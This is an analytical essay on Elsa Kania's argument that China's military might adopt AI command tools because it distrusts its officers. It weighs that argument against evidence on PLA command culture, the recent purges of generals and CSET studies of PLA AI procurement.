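# Elsa Kania's argument that China's military may rely on AI because it distrusts its officers

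## What Kania wrote, and where the idea came from

Elsa Kania, in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), suggested that China's military might come to rely on artificial intelligence in command because its leaders distrust their subordinates and keep decisions at the top. She also said the opposite could happen, because leaders who will not delegate to people may refuse to delegate to machines as well.

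Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, wrote the report as an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Her earlier work included a stint at the Department of Defense. A later biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also lists a research fellowship at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She is fluent in Mandarin and drew on open Chinese-language sources for the report, such as military newspapers, government plans, journal articles and patents.

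The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party and not to the state, through the Central Military Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. "Intelligentization" is the PLA's word for building AI into its forces and its way of fighting. Chinese officers see it as the stage after "informatization", the spread of networked information technology through the force. In 2017 this was still mostly theory. Google's AlphaGo program had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in the spring of 2016, and the PLA had responded with seminars on how such a program might help a commander. Kania found the PLA in the "early stages of speculation and experimentation", with no official AI strategy.

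Much of that speculation concerned decision support, meaning software that sorts information, makes predictions or proposes options while a person decides. PLA researchers paid close attention to Deep Green, a program that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran in the mid-2000s. It was meant to generate courses of action for a commander and estimate how each would turn out. Writers on military AI also classify systems by the human's role. A person "in the loop" approves each action, a person "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, and a person "out of the loop" has no part once the system is running. A commander who uses decision support is still in the loop. So "relying on AI" can mean giving a general better software or using a weapon that nobody supervises, and distrust of officers affects the case for each differently.

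### Robert Work's hypothesis

The idea has a precursor in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), a speech that Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, gave at a CNAS forum on December 14. His topic was the "third offset", a plan to use AI and autonomy to keep the American military ahead of Russia and China. He quoted Valery Gerasimov, Russia's chief of the general staff, on a future "fully roboticized unit" that could conduct operations independently. Returning to that remark later, Work offered what he called a hypothesis, that "authoritarian regimes who believe people are weaknesses in the machine" and "cannot be trusted" will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions."

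As evidence for this, Work cited the Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex, a scheme for linking sensors to precision weapons so that a force could hit targets soon after finding them. He told the audience that the Soviets had conceived of it as completely automated.

That is the only evidence in the speech, and it is weak. It is one case, and Work described a plan, not a working system. If he was right about the design, the example shows that an authoritarian state wanted automation, but not that it wanted it because it distrusted its soldiers. Speed is the obvious alternative explanation, and Work had used it a few minutes earlier when he argued that American air defense and cyber defense would have to run faster than people can react. He pointed to Israel's Iron Dome, which works out which incoming missiles will land harmlessly and lets them fall, and people don't generally take that system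 as a sign that Israel distrusts its soldiers.

Work did not press the point very hard. The passage was mainly about the quality of American personnel, whom he expected to outperform people raised under authoritarian rule. He then considered another outcome, in which competition pushes such regimes to give their people more initiative and their armed forces become more meritocratic. He described China in the speech as investing heavily in robotics and autonomy, but he drew the hypothesis from a Russian remark and a Soviet example.

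Kania quotes Work on page 36 of her report, where she presents the hypothesis as something he "has predicted". She leaves out the middle of his sentence, including the words "cannot be trusted", which is a little odd because those words are the closest to her own argument. She adds that the PLA "could see higher levels of automation as appealing", and then notes that PLA thinkers also stress collaboration between humans and machines.

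### The argument in *Battlefield Singularity*

Kania's main statement of the argument comes earlier, on pages 17 and 18, and begins with command culture. Kania writes that the PLA tends to centralize authority at higher levels and is reluctant to delegate it, which leaves "lower-ranked actors" little room for initiative. Information technology made this worse by letting senior commanders micromanage through "skip-echelon command", in which they bypass the officers in between and give orders directly to units several levels down. Kania reads the practice as a possible symptom of "bureaucratic immaturity and a tendency toward distrust of subordinates."

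She then writes that the PLA was recruiting better-educated officers and enlisted personnel and updating the political work meant to keep them loyal to the Party, but that old problems persisted. She suggests that AI "could appeal to the PLA as a way to circumvent and work around" these problems, but adds in the same sentence that they could also hinder the PLA in adopting AI. Automated systems often need operators with more training, so an army cannot make up for a shortage of skilled people just by buying such systems.

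She also sees a difficulty specific to a Party army, which may resist using AI if it seems to threaten the Party's authority. She gives a civilian example. The Chinese company Tencent had recently shut down two chatbots, one from Turing Robot and one from Microsoft, after they produced comments calling the Party "corrupt and incompetent".

Kania then reaches a similar conclusion from the PLA's long-standing treatment of war as a science, with heavy use of simulation and war-gaming. Because of this outlook and centralized command, she argues, the leadership may "rely more upon AI, rather than human judgment." She cites Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming, then the army commander in the Northern Theater Command, who wanted big data and cloud computing to make command more "scientific" and the battlefield more transparent. Li's remarks fit her point about science but do little to support the one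 about distrust, because a general who fully trusted his officers would also want a clearer view of the battlefield.

The counter-argument is that a leadership that is reluctant to delegate, and that keeps its most important capabilities under the highest command, may be just as reluctant to "delegate" to AI and risk losing control. Kania can point to the Strategic Support Force, which at the time ran space, cyber and electronic warfare and reported directly to the Central Military Commission. The commission seemed to keep similar control over the missile force. This evidence is stronger than any she offers for the original argument, but it concerns how the PLA handles strategic weapons, not software.

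The argument and the counter-argument conflict less than they appear to. A commander who distrusts his subordinates has much more use for software that lets him see and direct more himself than for a machine that acts without his approval. Kania comes close to this distinction on page 18, where she judges that the PLA is unlikely to move soon toward "full" autonomy, partly because it likes to centralize control and partly because its thinkers see advantages in combining human and artificial intelligence. But she doesn't separate the two kinds of reliance when she states the argument, and "rely more upon AI" could cover either, so anyone testing her suggestion has to choose one. Centralized command makes reliance on advisory tools for top commanders fairly plausible, and reliance on unsupervised weapons less so.

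Kania returns to distrust on page 36, where she compares American and Chinese attitudes to personnel. She writes that the PLA's "relative lack of trust in human personnel" could contribute to "a tendency to see AI as more reliable." She lists three signs of this distrust: the calls for better ideological and political work, the constant repetition of the slogan that "the Party commands the gun", and the anticorruption campaign then under way.

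On page 36 the Party doubts that its soldiers are loyal and honest, whereas on page 17 senior commanders doubt that their subordinates will make good decisions. The report also discusses a shortage of skill, which involves no suspicion. AI does not help equally with these three problems. Decision support might make a poorly trained officer better at planning, and the stronger version of the argument, which *Foreign Affairs* published in March 2026, has AI making up for a weak officer corps. It is harder to see how decision support would make a disloyal officer loyal, since he could ignore its recommendations. More natural remedies for disloyalty are surveillance or taking the officer out of the chain altogether, but Kania does not examine either in detail.

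She hedges repeatedly. On page 31 she writes that the "art of command" still seemed to elude automation, and she expects the PLA to pursue AI for particular command functions even if it "cannot fully replace the commander". On page 34 she warns that AI could aggravate micromanagement and mistrust, which would make distrust partly a result of the technology. On page 37, after quoting Work, she says it is "too early to come to a clear conclusion", and on page 44 she describes the whole analysis as "necessarily somewhat speculative". She leaves the central question open, and her research questions at the end include how a military's command culture might affect its willingness to rely on AI in making decisions.

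The argument is also a small part of the report. The executive summary does not mention distrust of subordinates. It refers more generally to "distinct strategic culture and organizational dynamics", and describes the PLA as possibly willing to take humans out of the loop but also likely to be concerned about control. The report's title refers to a different reason for automation, speed, which does not depend on distrust of officers. Some PLA writers expected a battlefield "singularity", when combat would move too fast for human minds to follow. Commanders would then keep ultimate authority but stop taking part in each decision.

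Short summaries of Kania's argument tend to differ from it in two ways. In them, Chinese leaders distrust *junior officers*, whereas Kania writes of "subordinates" and "lower-ranked actors", broader terms that can include generals and enlisted soldiers. In the summaries, the PLA also hands decisions to AI because it lacks combat experience. Kania discusses that lack on pages 15 and 28–29, but she connects it to simulation, war-gaming and training. PLA researchers hoped that AI would give their officers a more realistic opponent to practice against. At a contest in September 2017, an AI system called CASIA-Prophet beat human teams at a war game by seven to one. Such games are meant to train commanders to analyze a situation and make decisions themselves.

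### How much stood behind it

*Battlefield Singularity* has more than 330 endnotes and cites many sources on robots, research institutes and government plans. The passage about distrust draws on five notes, numbered 105 to 109, which give it little support.

In note 105, on her claim that the PLA centralizes authority, Kania concedes that there are "very few analyses available that explicitly address Chinese command culture". She directs readers to a 2015 study of PLA weaknesses by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, for its discussion of operational initiative. For skip-echelon command, she cites "one description of this practice" in note 106, an article about new trends in training from the military newspaper *PLA Daily*. Its web address dates it to January 2007, more than ten years before the report came out. The article may well describe the practice accurately, but a single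 article about training cannot establish how common the practice was in 2017. Kania provides no note for the further step from the practice to a motive of distrust.

For recruitment and political work, Kania refers in note 107 to "numerous allusions in PLA media" without naming any. Note 108 is the most important because it supports her key claim, that AI appeals to the PLA as a way around its human problems. It cites a July 2017 article on a Chinese military website about small, scattered units. In Kania's summary, AI might help such units with their missions, or with ideological work and psychological counseling. She does not report that the article discusses generals who would rather trust a machine than a subordinate. In note 109 she thanks a colleague, John Costello, for pointing out that the same human problems could hinder adoption.

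The statement on page 36 about a "relative lack of trust" has no endnote, and Kania does not cite any Chinese officer or official in these passages who gives distrust as a reason for wanting AI. Her argument is therefore an inference. It could still be right, since an army that distrusted its officers would be unlikely to say so in its own newspaper, and outsiders may only be able to infer distrust from how the army behaves. The premise about centralized command has some support, the premise about distrust has less, and the step from distrust to AI is essentially Kania's own conjecture.

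### Her writing before and after

The distrust argument seems to have entered Kania's work during 2017. In February, nine months before the report, she gave the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission much of the same material in *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). She described the PLA's interest in AlphaGo, its work on command software and the battlefield singularity, and relayed a PLA researcher's image of AI as a "computer joint staff" (page 23). She did not mention distrust when explaining why China's approach might diverge from America's, and cited only China's "distinctive strategic culture" (page 20).

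The testimony also gives a more ordinary reason for autonomy. On page 12, Kania observes that an enemy can jam or hack the satellite links that control drones over long distances. The PLA knew this well and had apparently exploited the weakness in others' drones. It might therefore rely less on satellite control than the United States does and move faster toward drones that can operate on their own. For this reason, the PLA would make some of the same purchases even if Chinese generals trusted their subordinates.

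A month after the report, Kania published *The Human Factor in the "Unmanned" Systems of the People's Liberation Army* (2017) in The Strategy Bridge, about the people who operate Chinese drones. She repeated that the PLA seems to have "less of an aversion" than the American military to taking humans out of the loop where that brings an advantage, but she did not repeat the suggestion that distrust might be the reason. She called it a "myth" that unmanned systems tend to replace humans and let a force manage with fewer and less expert people, because in practice the systems often require more specialized training.

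Most of the article describes the PLA's investment in its drone operators. The PLA had started its first course for drone cadets in 1994, nearly a dozen of its academies had taught the subject, and in 2016 Xi told a sergeant who had trained an estimated 80 percent of the PLA's drone specialists to "cultivate good personnel". One of Kania's cases does not fit well with the picture of lower ranks who cannot act on their own. Li Changyong, who took command of a drone battalion in 2012, found that standard regulations were lacking and compiled lengthy ones himself after consulting the manufacturers. Kania had seen several similar stories in the PLA press. These were flattering profiles in official media, and writing a manual in peacetime is very different from making decisions under fire, so they count only modestly against the argument. Still, the PLA was praising initiative in fairly junior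 people, in a field where one might expect it to prefer machines.

By June 2019 Kania was giving yet another reason. *Will China leapfrog the US in AI on the back of commercial technology* (Air Force Times, 2019) quotes her as saying that AI appeals to the PLA "in part because it has fewer legacy systems". A military with less old equipment can design new systems around AI from the start instead of adapting what it already owns. "In part" leaves room for other motives, including distrust. But such a military would have good reason to buy AI whatever it thought of its officers, so the purchases alone cannot show that distrust motivated them.

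## How the Chinese military treats its officers, and whether distrust leads to automation

Purchases alone don't show why the PLA wants AI, so the way it treats its officers is a better place to look for distrust. There is good evidence that the PLA keeps decisions at the top and that its officers lack combat experience, and plenty that its leaders doubt them. But doubts about officers' skill call for different remedies than doubts about their loyalty, and the most dramatic evidence concerns generals.

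### Who makes the decisions

RAND's *China's Incomplete Military Transformation*, the 2015 study to which Kania refers readers, describes a tendency at lower levels to avoid decisions and push them up the chain of command. RAND warns that front-line units may therefore respond slowly to fleeting targets and may lose morale while they wait for orders. Kania's account is similar and uses the same phrase, "lower-ranked actors". But the passage is only two sentences long and has no citations, and RAND does not attribute the habit to distrust there. Junior officers could also produce this pattern by passing decisions upward to stay out of trouble, even if their superiors trusted them.

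Some of the constraint is built into the PLA's structure. From company level to the highest headquarters, commanders share responsibility with political officers, whose work includes keeping the force loyal to the Party. Dennis Blasko, a retired American army officer who supplied sources for the RAND study, explained this in War on the Rocks' *Ten Reasons Why China Will Have Trouble Fighting a Modern War*. *Officer and Enlisted Quality Comparison in the US and PLA*, an Air University article, adds that neither officer can decide alone, and that one who fails to consult the other risks being reported to the Party committee. Its conclusion that the commander cannot exercise any initiative goes too far, because two officers in the same company can agree on something without asking headquarters. Still, the system shows political distrust at quite junior levels, and the Party has responded to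 it by adding a second person.

The PLA's own press also discusses officers' lack of skill. *PLA Weaknesses and Xi's Concerns about PLA Capabilities* (Blasko, 2019) collects the slogans that Chinese leaders use to criticize the force. The "Two Inabilities", which they revived in 2013, are that the PLA is not good enough at fighting a modern war and that its officers are not good enough at commanding one. The "Five Incapables", from 2015, are that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected.

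The Chinese sentence in Blasko's footnote says that these commanders fail once they are away from their headquarters staff, a condition his translation leaves out. Software that does staff work might help such officers quite a lot. The slogan is probably the best support in the PLA's own words for the idea that AI could compensate for weak officers, although it does not mention AI.

Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard found that, by the end of 2018, 163 articles in *PLA Daily* had used the phrase "Five Incapables" and 169 had used "Two Inabilities". These counts measure how much the leadership wanted to talk about officers' failings, and nobody has published the share of officers who have them. Some units began reporting faults to impress their superiors, which the military press called the "problem show".

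The PLA responded to the slogans mostly by training people. In the summer of 2018, all four services held sessions for senior officers on the "Five Incapables", and more than 200 Rocket Force generals and field-grade officers attended one. That December, Xi blamed the persistence of the "Two Inabilities" on the management system, the joint command system, the force structure and slow policy reform. These are organizational faults, which an army can have without distrusting its officers.

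Blasko also found signs of more delegation. The army was trying to give brigade and battalion commanders more authority to operate independently, and individual brigades were writing their own rules on what battalion staff could decide. Some battalion commanders still tried to run a "one-man show", but Blasko puts this down to unfamiliarity with what their new staffs could do. In the navy, officers were debating whether to stop posting senior "instructor captains" aboard ships to guide the captain, a practice that critics called baby-sitting. A destroyer flotilla commander agreed that captains should command independently, but wanted to move cautiously and write detailed rules first. In January 2019 the Central Military Commission advised that honest mistakes made while taking the initiative should not harm an officer's career.

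These were plans and debates, and official encouragement to take risks may not change much. One expert quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall* thinks the approval system still gives commanders little incentive to take initiative, and another, Heath, calls the PLA's structural reforms "perpetually half-hearted and incomplete". Kania's premise about centralized command therefore seems to describe the PLA's habits more accurately than what its leadership wants, at least for battalions and ships.

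### A force without recent wars

The PLA last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam. Clashes on their border continued in the 1980s, and in 1988 the Chinese navy fought Vietnam over Johnson South Reef in the South China Sea. An officer who joined at 18 that year would be 56 in 2026.

The later operations that RAND lists include UN peacekeeping and, since the end of 2008, naval patrols against pirates in the Gulf of Aden. In 2011 the air force sent four transport planes to help evacuate Chinese citizens from Libya, while a frigate watched over the ships leaving Benghazi. These operations provide useful practice in logistics and in working far from home, but not in commanding against a capable enemy.

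In 2009 Zhang Youxia, then commander of the Shenyang Military Region, said that the PLA had not been in combat for many years and that its gap with foreign militaries in this respect was "growing day by day". Blasko reports that *PLA Daily* used "peace disease" and two similar terms roughly 565 times between 2012 and the middle of 2018.

A military without combat experience has good reason to want realistic simulations and planning software. But almost no senior officers have fought in a war, so inexperience is a poor reason for them to distrust junior officers in particular. A general who has never commanded in war might want AI advice because he doubts himself.

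### Loyalty and the purges

One of the slogans Blasko covers, the "Three Whethers", is directly about loyalty. It first appeared in 2014, and its first question is whether the armed forces can always maintain the Party's absolute leadership. Johnston found the phrase in only 27 articles, though the number grew each year. The low count doesn't show that the leadership worries far more about skill than loyalty, because Blasko left out several other slogans about ideology, discipline and corruption.

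According to RAND, the PLA strictly limits foreigners' contact with the officers who command its field forces and would lead troops in a war, because it worries that foreign influence could make them politically unreliable. This is a more concrete sign that the PLA distrusts them, though the concern is their politics rather than their skill.

The purges are the most visible evidence. On January 24, 2026, China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, then vice chairman of the Central Military Commission and second only to Xi in the military, and Liu Zhenli, the commission's chief of joint staff. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) calls them the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges* (Li, 2026) reports that Zhang had served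 in the 1979 war and Liu in the later border fighting. It also cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Xi's campaign had probably removed more than 100 senior commanders since 2022.

In September the Party expelled both men. AP's *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026) reports the official charges, which included being "disloyal and dishonest to the Party", taking an "enormous amount of money" and abusing their power to help others win promotion. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) adds dereliction of duty, the one charge that might concern how well they did their jobs. Official charges may not be the real reasons, and the two may have been expelled for their professional judgment. Lim mentions that some analysts suggest they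 had argued with Xi about the pace of modernization, because they thought nobody could build real joint fighting ability on a political timetable.

That left two of the commission's seven members, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had made his career in discipline inspection and never commanded troops. Lim noted in August that a single plenary session of the Party's Central Committee could fill the gaps, and took the delay as a sign that Xi found them acceptable. The committee then met for four days in late October. It promoted Zhang to the Politburo but left him as the commission's only member besides Xi, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). The most recent count, on November 4 in Mann's *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026), was still two out of seven, so Lim's reading has held up so far.

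All this is strong evidence that Xi distrusts his generals, but weak evidence about everyone below them. Unlike a battalion commander, a vice chairman has allies, controls promotions and could in principle challenge Xi, so a leader might purge vice chairmen and hardly think about battalion commanders. He might even come to depend more on lower-ranking officers, since somebody has to run the units whose generals have gone. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) describes newly promoted full generals in charge of key commands, with acting or unconfirmed officers apparently in many other senior posts.

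Of the charges against Zhang and Liu, the one about promotions bears most directly on the lower ranks. If they helped people into jobs for money, Xi has reason to doubt both the loyalty and the ability of those people. It is unknown how far down the ranks that suspicion reaches.

The purges also show that when Xi distrusts someone, he investigates and removes them, and promotes the investigator. He removed his most experienced commanders without having similarly experienced replacements, which suggests that he put loyalty ahead of skill. Lim goes further and interprets the turn to AI as an attempt to make up for the commanders Xi no longer trusts. The purges and the turn to AI happened in the same years, but the PLA was already interested in AI command tools in 2016, long before most of these removals.

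### Three ways to use AI in command

If Chinese leaders do distrust their officers, what they should want from AI depends on how they would use it. AI can advise the top commander, help the top commander control distant units directly, or act without anyone's approval.

An invented example illustrates the difference. An air-defense battalion on the coast sees six unidentified aircraft on its radar, four minutes away, and then loses contact with headquarters.

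If the PLA uses AI only to advise the top commander, the software stays at headquarters, where it combines radar pictures and suggests which battalions should fire. A commander who distrusts his subordinates will like this because he no longer has to rely on their opinion of what is happening. But when headquarters loses contact with a battalion, the advice cannot reach it, and the battalion's commander must decide for himself.

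Under direct control, headquarters sends firing orders to individual launchers, a form of skip-echelon command. A general's staff could do this for a few battalions at most without software, but might manage dozens with it. This arrangement suits a distrustful leader best, but it also fails worst when the link breaks, because the battalion commander has had little practice making decisions.

If the system may act without approval, it applies its rules and keeps working. This would appeal to a distrustful leader because the machine will not panic, defect or wait for orders that cannot arrive. But the leader can no longer control the machine either. If the six aircraft are airliners, or Chinese fighters with broken radios, nobody at headquarters can call off the missiles. A leader who refuses to let a major decide whether to fire may be just as reluctant to leave the decision to software.

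Some invented numbers show how a leader who distrusts an officer could still be worse off with a machine. Suppose the leader expects the officer to wrongly hold fire in three out of ten real attacks, and the machine in one out of ten. Over ten attacks, the machine gets two more right. But contact also fails in peacetime. Suppose this happens a hundred times for every real attack, always with innocent aircraft nearby, and that the machine wrongly fires once in two hundred such cases, while the officer never does. Over the thousand peacetime failures that accompany ten attacks, the machine shoots down five innocent aircraft. Even if the leader expected the officer to fail in six attacks out of ten, the machine would respond correctly to only five more attacks than the officer, and it would still shoot down five innocent aircraft.

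In a war, enemy jamming would cause most of the failures, and civilian aircraft would mostly be gone. With two harmless failures for every real attack instead of a hundred, the machine would make one wrongful shot per hundred attacks. The shift from peace to war matters more here than how much the leader trusts the officer, and even a trusting leader would be tempted to automate.

Even an autonomous system offers a leader limited protection against a disloyal officer, because an officer who is next to the system can switch it off. The leader would also have to trust the people who wrote the software and the crew who maintain the system.

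Distrust could lead indirectly to full autonomy. If the leadership controls everything from the center, its units will be unable to cope alone, and an enemy who knows this will attack their communications. The PLA might then give machines authority to act because it had never taught its officers to act on their own. That would fit Kania's suggestion fairly well, but it depends on the PLA neglecting the training and delegation that Blasko saw it attempting.

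### Do authoritarian states prefer machines?

Work's hypothesis was broader than Kania's, because he expected authoritarian regimes in general to move toward total automation. His Soviet example looks weaker beside the history he gave earlier in the same speech. He said the United States began a research program on precise conventional weapons in 1973 and demonstrated the results in 1977 as Assault Breaker. The Soviets called this kind of weapon a "reconnaissance-strike complex". The demonstration alarmed them, and they held a large exercise based on what they thought had happened. Within five years, the head of their General Staff had concluded that such weapons could be as effective as tactical nuclear ones.

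On this account, the Soviets were reacting to an American invention that threatened to destroy their tank forces quickly and from far away. A state in that position has good reason to automate its own version even if it trusts its soldiers. Work also called the Soviets a "very deterministic, doctrinal opponent", which resembles Kania's separate point about the PLA's belief that war is a science. He linked the fully automated Soviet design to distrust of people, but he cited no source for either the design or the motive.

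A general argument on the other side is Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay's claim that AI makes human judgment more important in war. In the air-defense example, somebody must decide in advance what counts as hostile and how much risk to airliners is acceptable. A centralizing leadership may like this, because it can write those rules at headquarters and impose them on every battalion. But rules written in advance will not cover everything, and when they fail, someone on the spot has to notice and step in. That takes an officer who can judge a situation and deal with the unexpected, two of the five things the PLA says some of its commanders cannot do.

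## What the Chinese military is buying and building

The PLA openly advertises for some of the software it wants, so there is a partial public record of whether it is buying software to rely less on officers it considers weak or unreliable. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined "more than 9,000" PLA requests for proposals from January 2023 to December 2024. In these requests, the PLA tells companies what it needs and invites bids.

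### What the PLA asked for

To find the requests, the researchers searched a larger collection of procurement documents for Chinese keywords and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judge whether each document concerned AI. Their criteria were broad. The keywords for project titles included "data", "software" and "server", and their definition of AI-related work included collecting and labeling data. They then read a large subset by hand, focusing on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting. They mostly left robots, vehicles, chips and training systems for later papers.

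Probasco and colleagues chose not to count the requests by task, because some give too little detail and others cover several tasks at once. The share that concerns decision support is therefore unknown, and the 9,000 requests can't all be assumed to be attempts to assist or replace commanders. Probasco and colleagues also omit references to individual requests, which are no longer online, so outsiders can examine only the quoted fragments.

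The PLA wanted software to follow world events by collecting news, social media posts and business data, partly by crawling the web, and combining them with maps. The software would display major events as they developed. In one case, it would also tabulate the time, place and circumstances of certain kinds of events and predict where they would lead. A person would decide what to do with this information, and at least one other system would help commanders plan their response.

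For targeting, the PLA asked for software that combines data from several sensors, so that an operator can follow a ship without comparing the returns from each one. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, locating and identifying it, tracking it, choosing a weapon and the timing, engaging, and assessing the damage. Most of the requests concerned the first three steps, before the decision to fire, and a few concerned the damage assessment afterward.

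A system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles is closer to what a headquarters that distrusts its officers might want. Probasco and colleagues note that decision support can centralize command, and this system could let one center do work that would otherwise take many units. But they list it among systems for coordinating autonomous platforms, and any military with many drones needs a way for a few people to control them.

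The PLA's clearest requests for machines that act by themselves are in cyber defense, where it wanted software to monitor network activity and respond automatically to a vulnerability. The need to respond quickly, which Work also cited in his speech, explains this well enough.

Most of the projects had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. They think many were prototypes or trial purchases, and they do not know which ones led to anything the PLA adopted.

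Contract awards are better evidence that the PLA went ahead. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. The 2,090 notices with a listed value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. Classified contracts are missing, so the true total is certainly higher. CSET's 2021 study *Harnessed Lightning* estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. It listed intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare and autonomous vehicles as the main uses, and did not include command decisions.

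A few of the later awards concern command. iFlytek Digital, a company with close ties to the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, won a contract for an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System". Northwestern Polytechnical University won a contract worth nearly $167,000 for a decision control system that integrates humans and machines. These are only titles, and they don't show which officers would use the systems or what the software could do without their approval.

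### The argument in *Foreign Affairs*

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, who also wrote the wish-list study, published a stronger version of the distrust argument in *Foreign Affairs* on March 2, 2026. In *China's AI Arsenal*, they write that China's leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command" and fear that a fast-changing war would be too much for it. In their view, decision support could help these leaders anticipate an enemy's movements and overcome their limited battlefield experience. They also suggest that the PLA "may be tempted" to use such systems as alternatives to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps". Lim, who replied to the article in August, calls this the substitution thesis.

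The article states as fact that China's military distrusts its officers, and hedges only the claim that it may substitute AI for them. It also joins distrust to inexperience, which Kania kept separate in 2017. This partly helps the argument, because inexperience gives leaders a reason to doubt their officers' judgment, and software might help with judgment. But the first passage describes the PLA's leaders as inexperienced, while the second describes the officer corps that way. If both are inexperienced, the leaders have as much reason to want advice for themselves as a substitute for their subordinates.

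The wish-list study used an existing claim, that the PLA distrusts its officers, to interpret the requests. Its executive summary says the PLA "views" decision support as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Its conclusions are more tentative, saying the PLA "may be particularly interested" in such systems because it lacks trust in its officers' decision-making skills. The endnote there cites no request or Chinese document, only Bresnick's December 2024 article in *Foreign Affairs*. CSET's summary of *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024) mentions better decision-making, operational precision and the allocation of resources as China's aims.

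The CSET researchers' publications do not show whether they took the idea from Kania, who held a fellowship at CSET, or arrived at it independently. The *Foreign Affairs* article does not name her, and she does not appear in the endnotes of the wish-list study. McFaul and colleagues cite her in their study of contract awards, but on the subject of China's policy of combining civilian and military industry.

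Bresnick makes a point close to Kania's counter-argument in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, writing that the PLA's centralized decision-making "may inhibit" its ability to use decision support. The two positions are compatible, since an army could want these tools because it is centralized and then use them badly for the same reason. But they make the argument hard to test with procurement data, because heavy buying would fit the claim that centralization creates demand for the tools, and poor results would fit the claim that it hinders their use.

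The *Foreign Affairs* article discusses systems that support decisions. The Decoder's retelling, *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, instead reports that the PLA is experimenting with "autonomous decision-making systems", which suggests that the systems make the decisions themselves.

### From purchases to motives

Whether or not it trusts its officers, an army would ask for software that finds ships in satellite images and helps headquarters plan if it collects more sensor data than its people can read and expects to fight an enemy with fast missiles. A request for such software is therefore very weak evidence that an army distrusts its officers.

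The *Foreign Affairs* article describes comparable American tools. The American military has Thunderforge for planning joint operations, the Maven Smart System for targeting and battlefield awareness, and the Joint Fires Network for command and control. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul count operational experience among America's advantages, so a lack of experience cannot be the main reason the United States buys these tools. They think the two countries might use them differently because American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but this difference in policy does not show up in what the two militaries buy.

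They also find that, on top of the tools that the United States has, the PLA wants systems that track international news, identify the political views of foreign populations and predict social unrest. The PLA's interest in these systems has little to do with weak officers, because even an excellent battalion commander could not forecast unrest in a foreign capital.

Distrust might explain the interest in news and other public data. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), from the American think tank FPRI, argues that Chinese intelligence officers hesitate to send unwelcome assessments upward, and that AI trained on their reports would inherit the distortions. A leader who knew this might prefer software that uses newspapers and commercial satellites, because its data would not have to pass through his subordinates. This explanation is speculative,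 and such software would have a different problem, since an enemy could flood social media with false signals, as the *Foreign Affairs* article points out.

None of the PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues quote gives officers' quality or loyalty as a reason for wanting decision support. This is only weak evidence against Kania's argument, because a procurement office has no need to tell software companies about the military's weaknesses. Chinese journals would be a better place to look. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick read 130 Chinese articles on military AI, 59 of which discuss obstacles to developing or using it. Some raise concerns about the workforce, but he set those concerns aside to concentrate on technology, standards and testing.

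More recent articles by PLA academics give other reasons for using AI. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site that summarized a Bloomberg report in August, a major general who heads a PLA engineering university argued in a journal article that AI should automate decisions in real time to stay ahead of the enemy. Other scholars writing in the same journal want algorithms to help commanders process information and draw up plans.

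The PLA's requests for surveillance tools are the ones that most plausibly reflect distrust of its own people. It wanted one tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people and another to search WeChat and Alipay payments for signs of gambling. A third request was for "scoring of and early warning about personnel", based on the dangerous websites where they had registered. Probasco and colleagues cannot tell whether the targets are soldiers or civilians. If they are soldiers, the PLA is responding to doubts about loyalty much as it does with political officers, by watching people while leaving them in their jobs.

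Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, writes that if corruption continues in the PLA's high ranks, its leaders could seek AI-enabled command "as a means to overcome potential disloyalty". She thinks AI-enabled command is a long way off, and that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces because they lack reliable information.

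### Systems in use and on trial

The PLA has long wanted tools to help its commanders. In 2015, Liu Zhong, a Chinese researcher on command systems, was working on an "external brain" for them. But Jacob Stokes, an analyst at the think tank CNAS, judged in its *How AI is changing warfare* (2024) that none of the PLA's military power yet appeared to have "meaningful levels of autonomy enabled by AI".

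The most relevant recent case is an AI agent for battalion commanders, which the South China Morning Post described in April 2026 in *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*. In that report, the agent sits beside the commander during a simulated amphibious assault. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that the agent made decisions 43 percent faster than experienced commanders and was over 90 percent accurate. The accuracy figure is for identifying relevant information, which is a narrower task than making good decisions. The two outlets differ on whether the PLA has "reportedly deployed" the agent or is still testing it.

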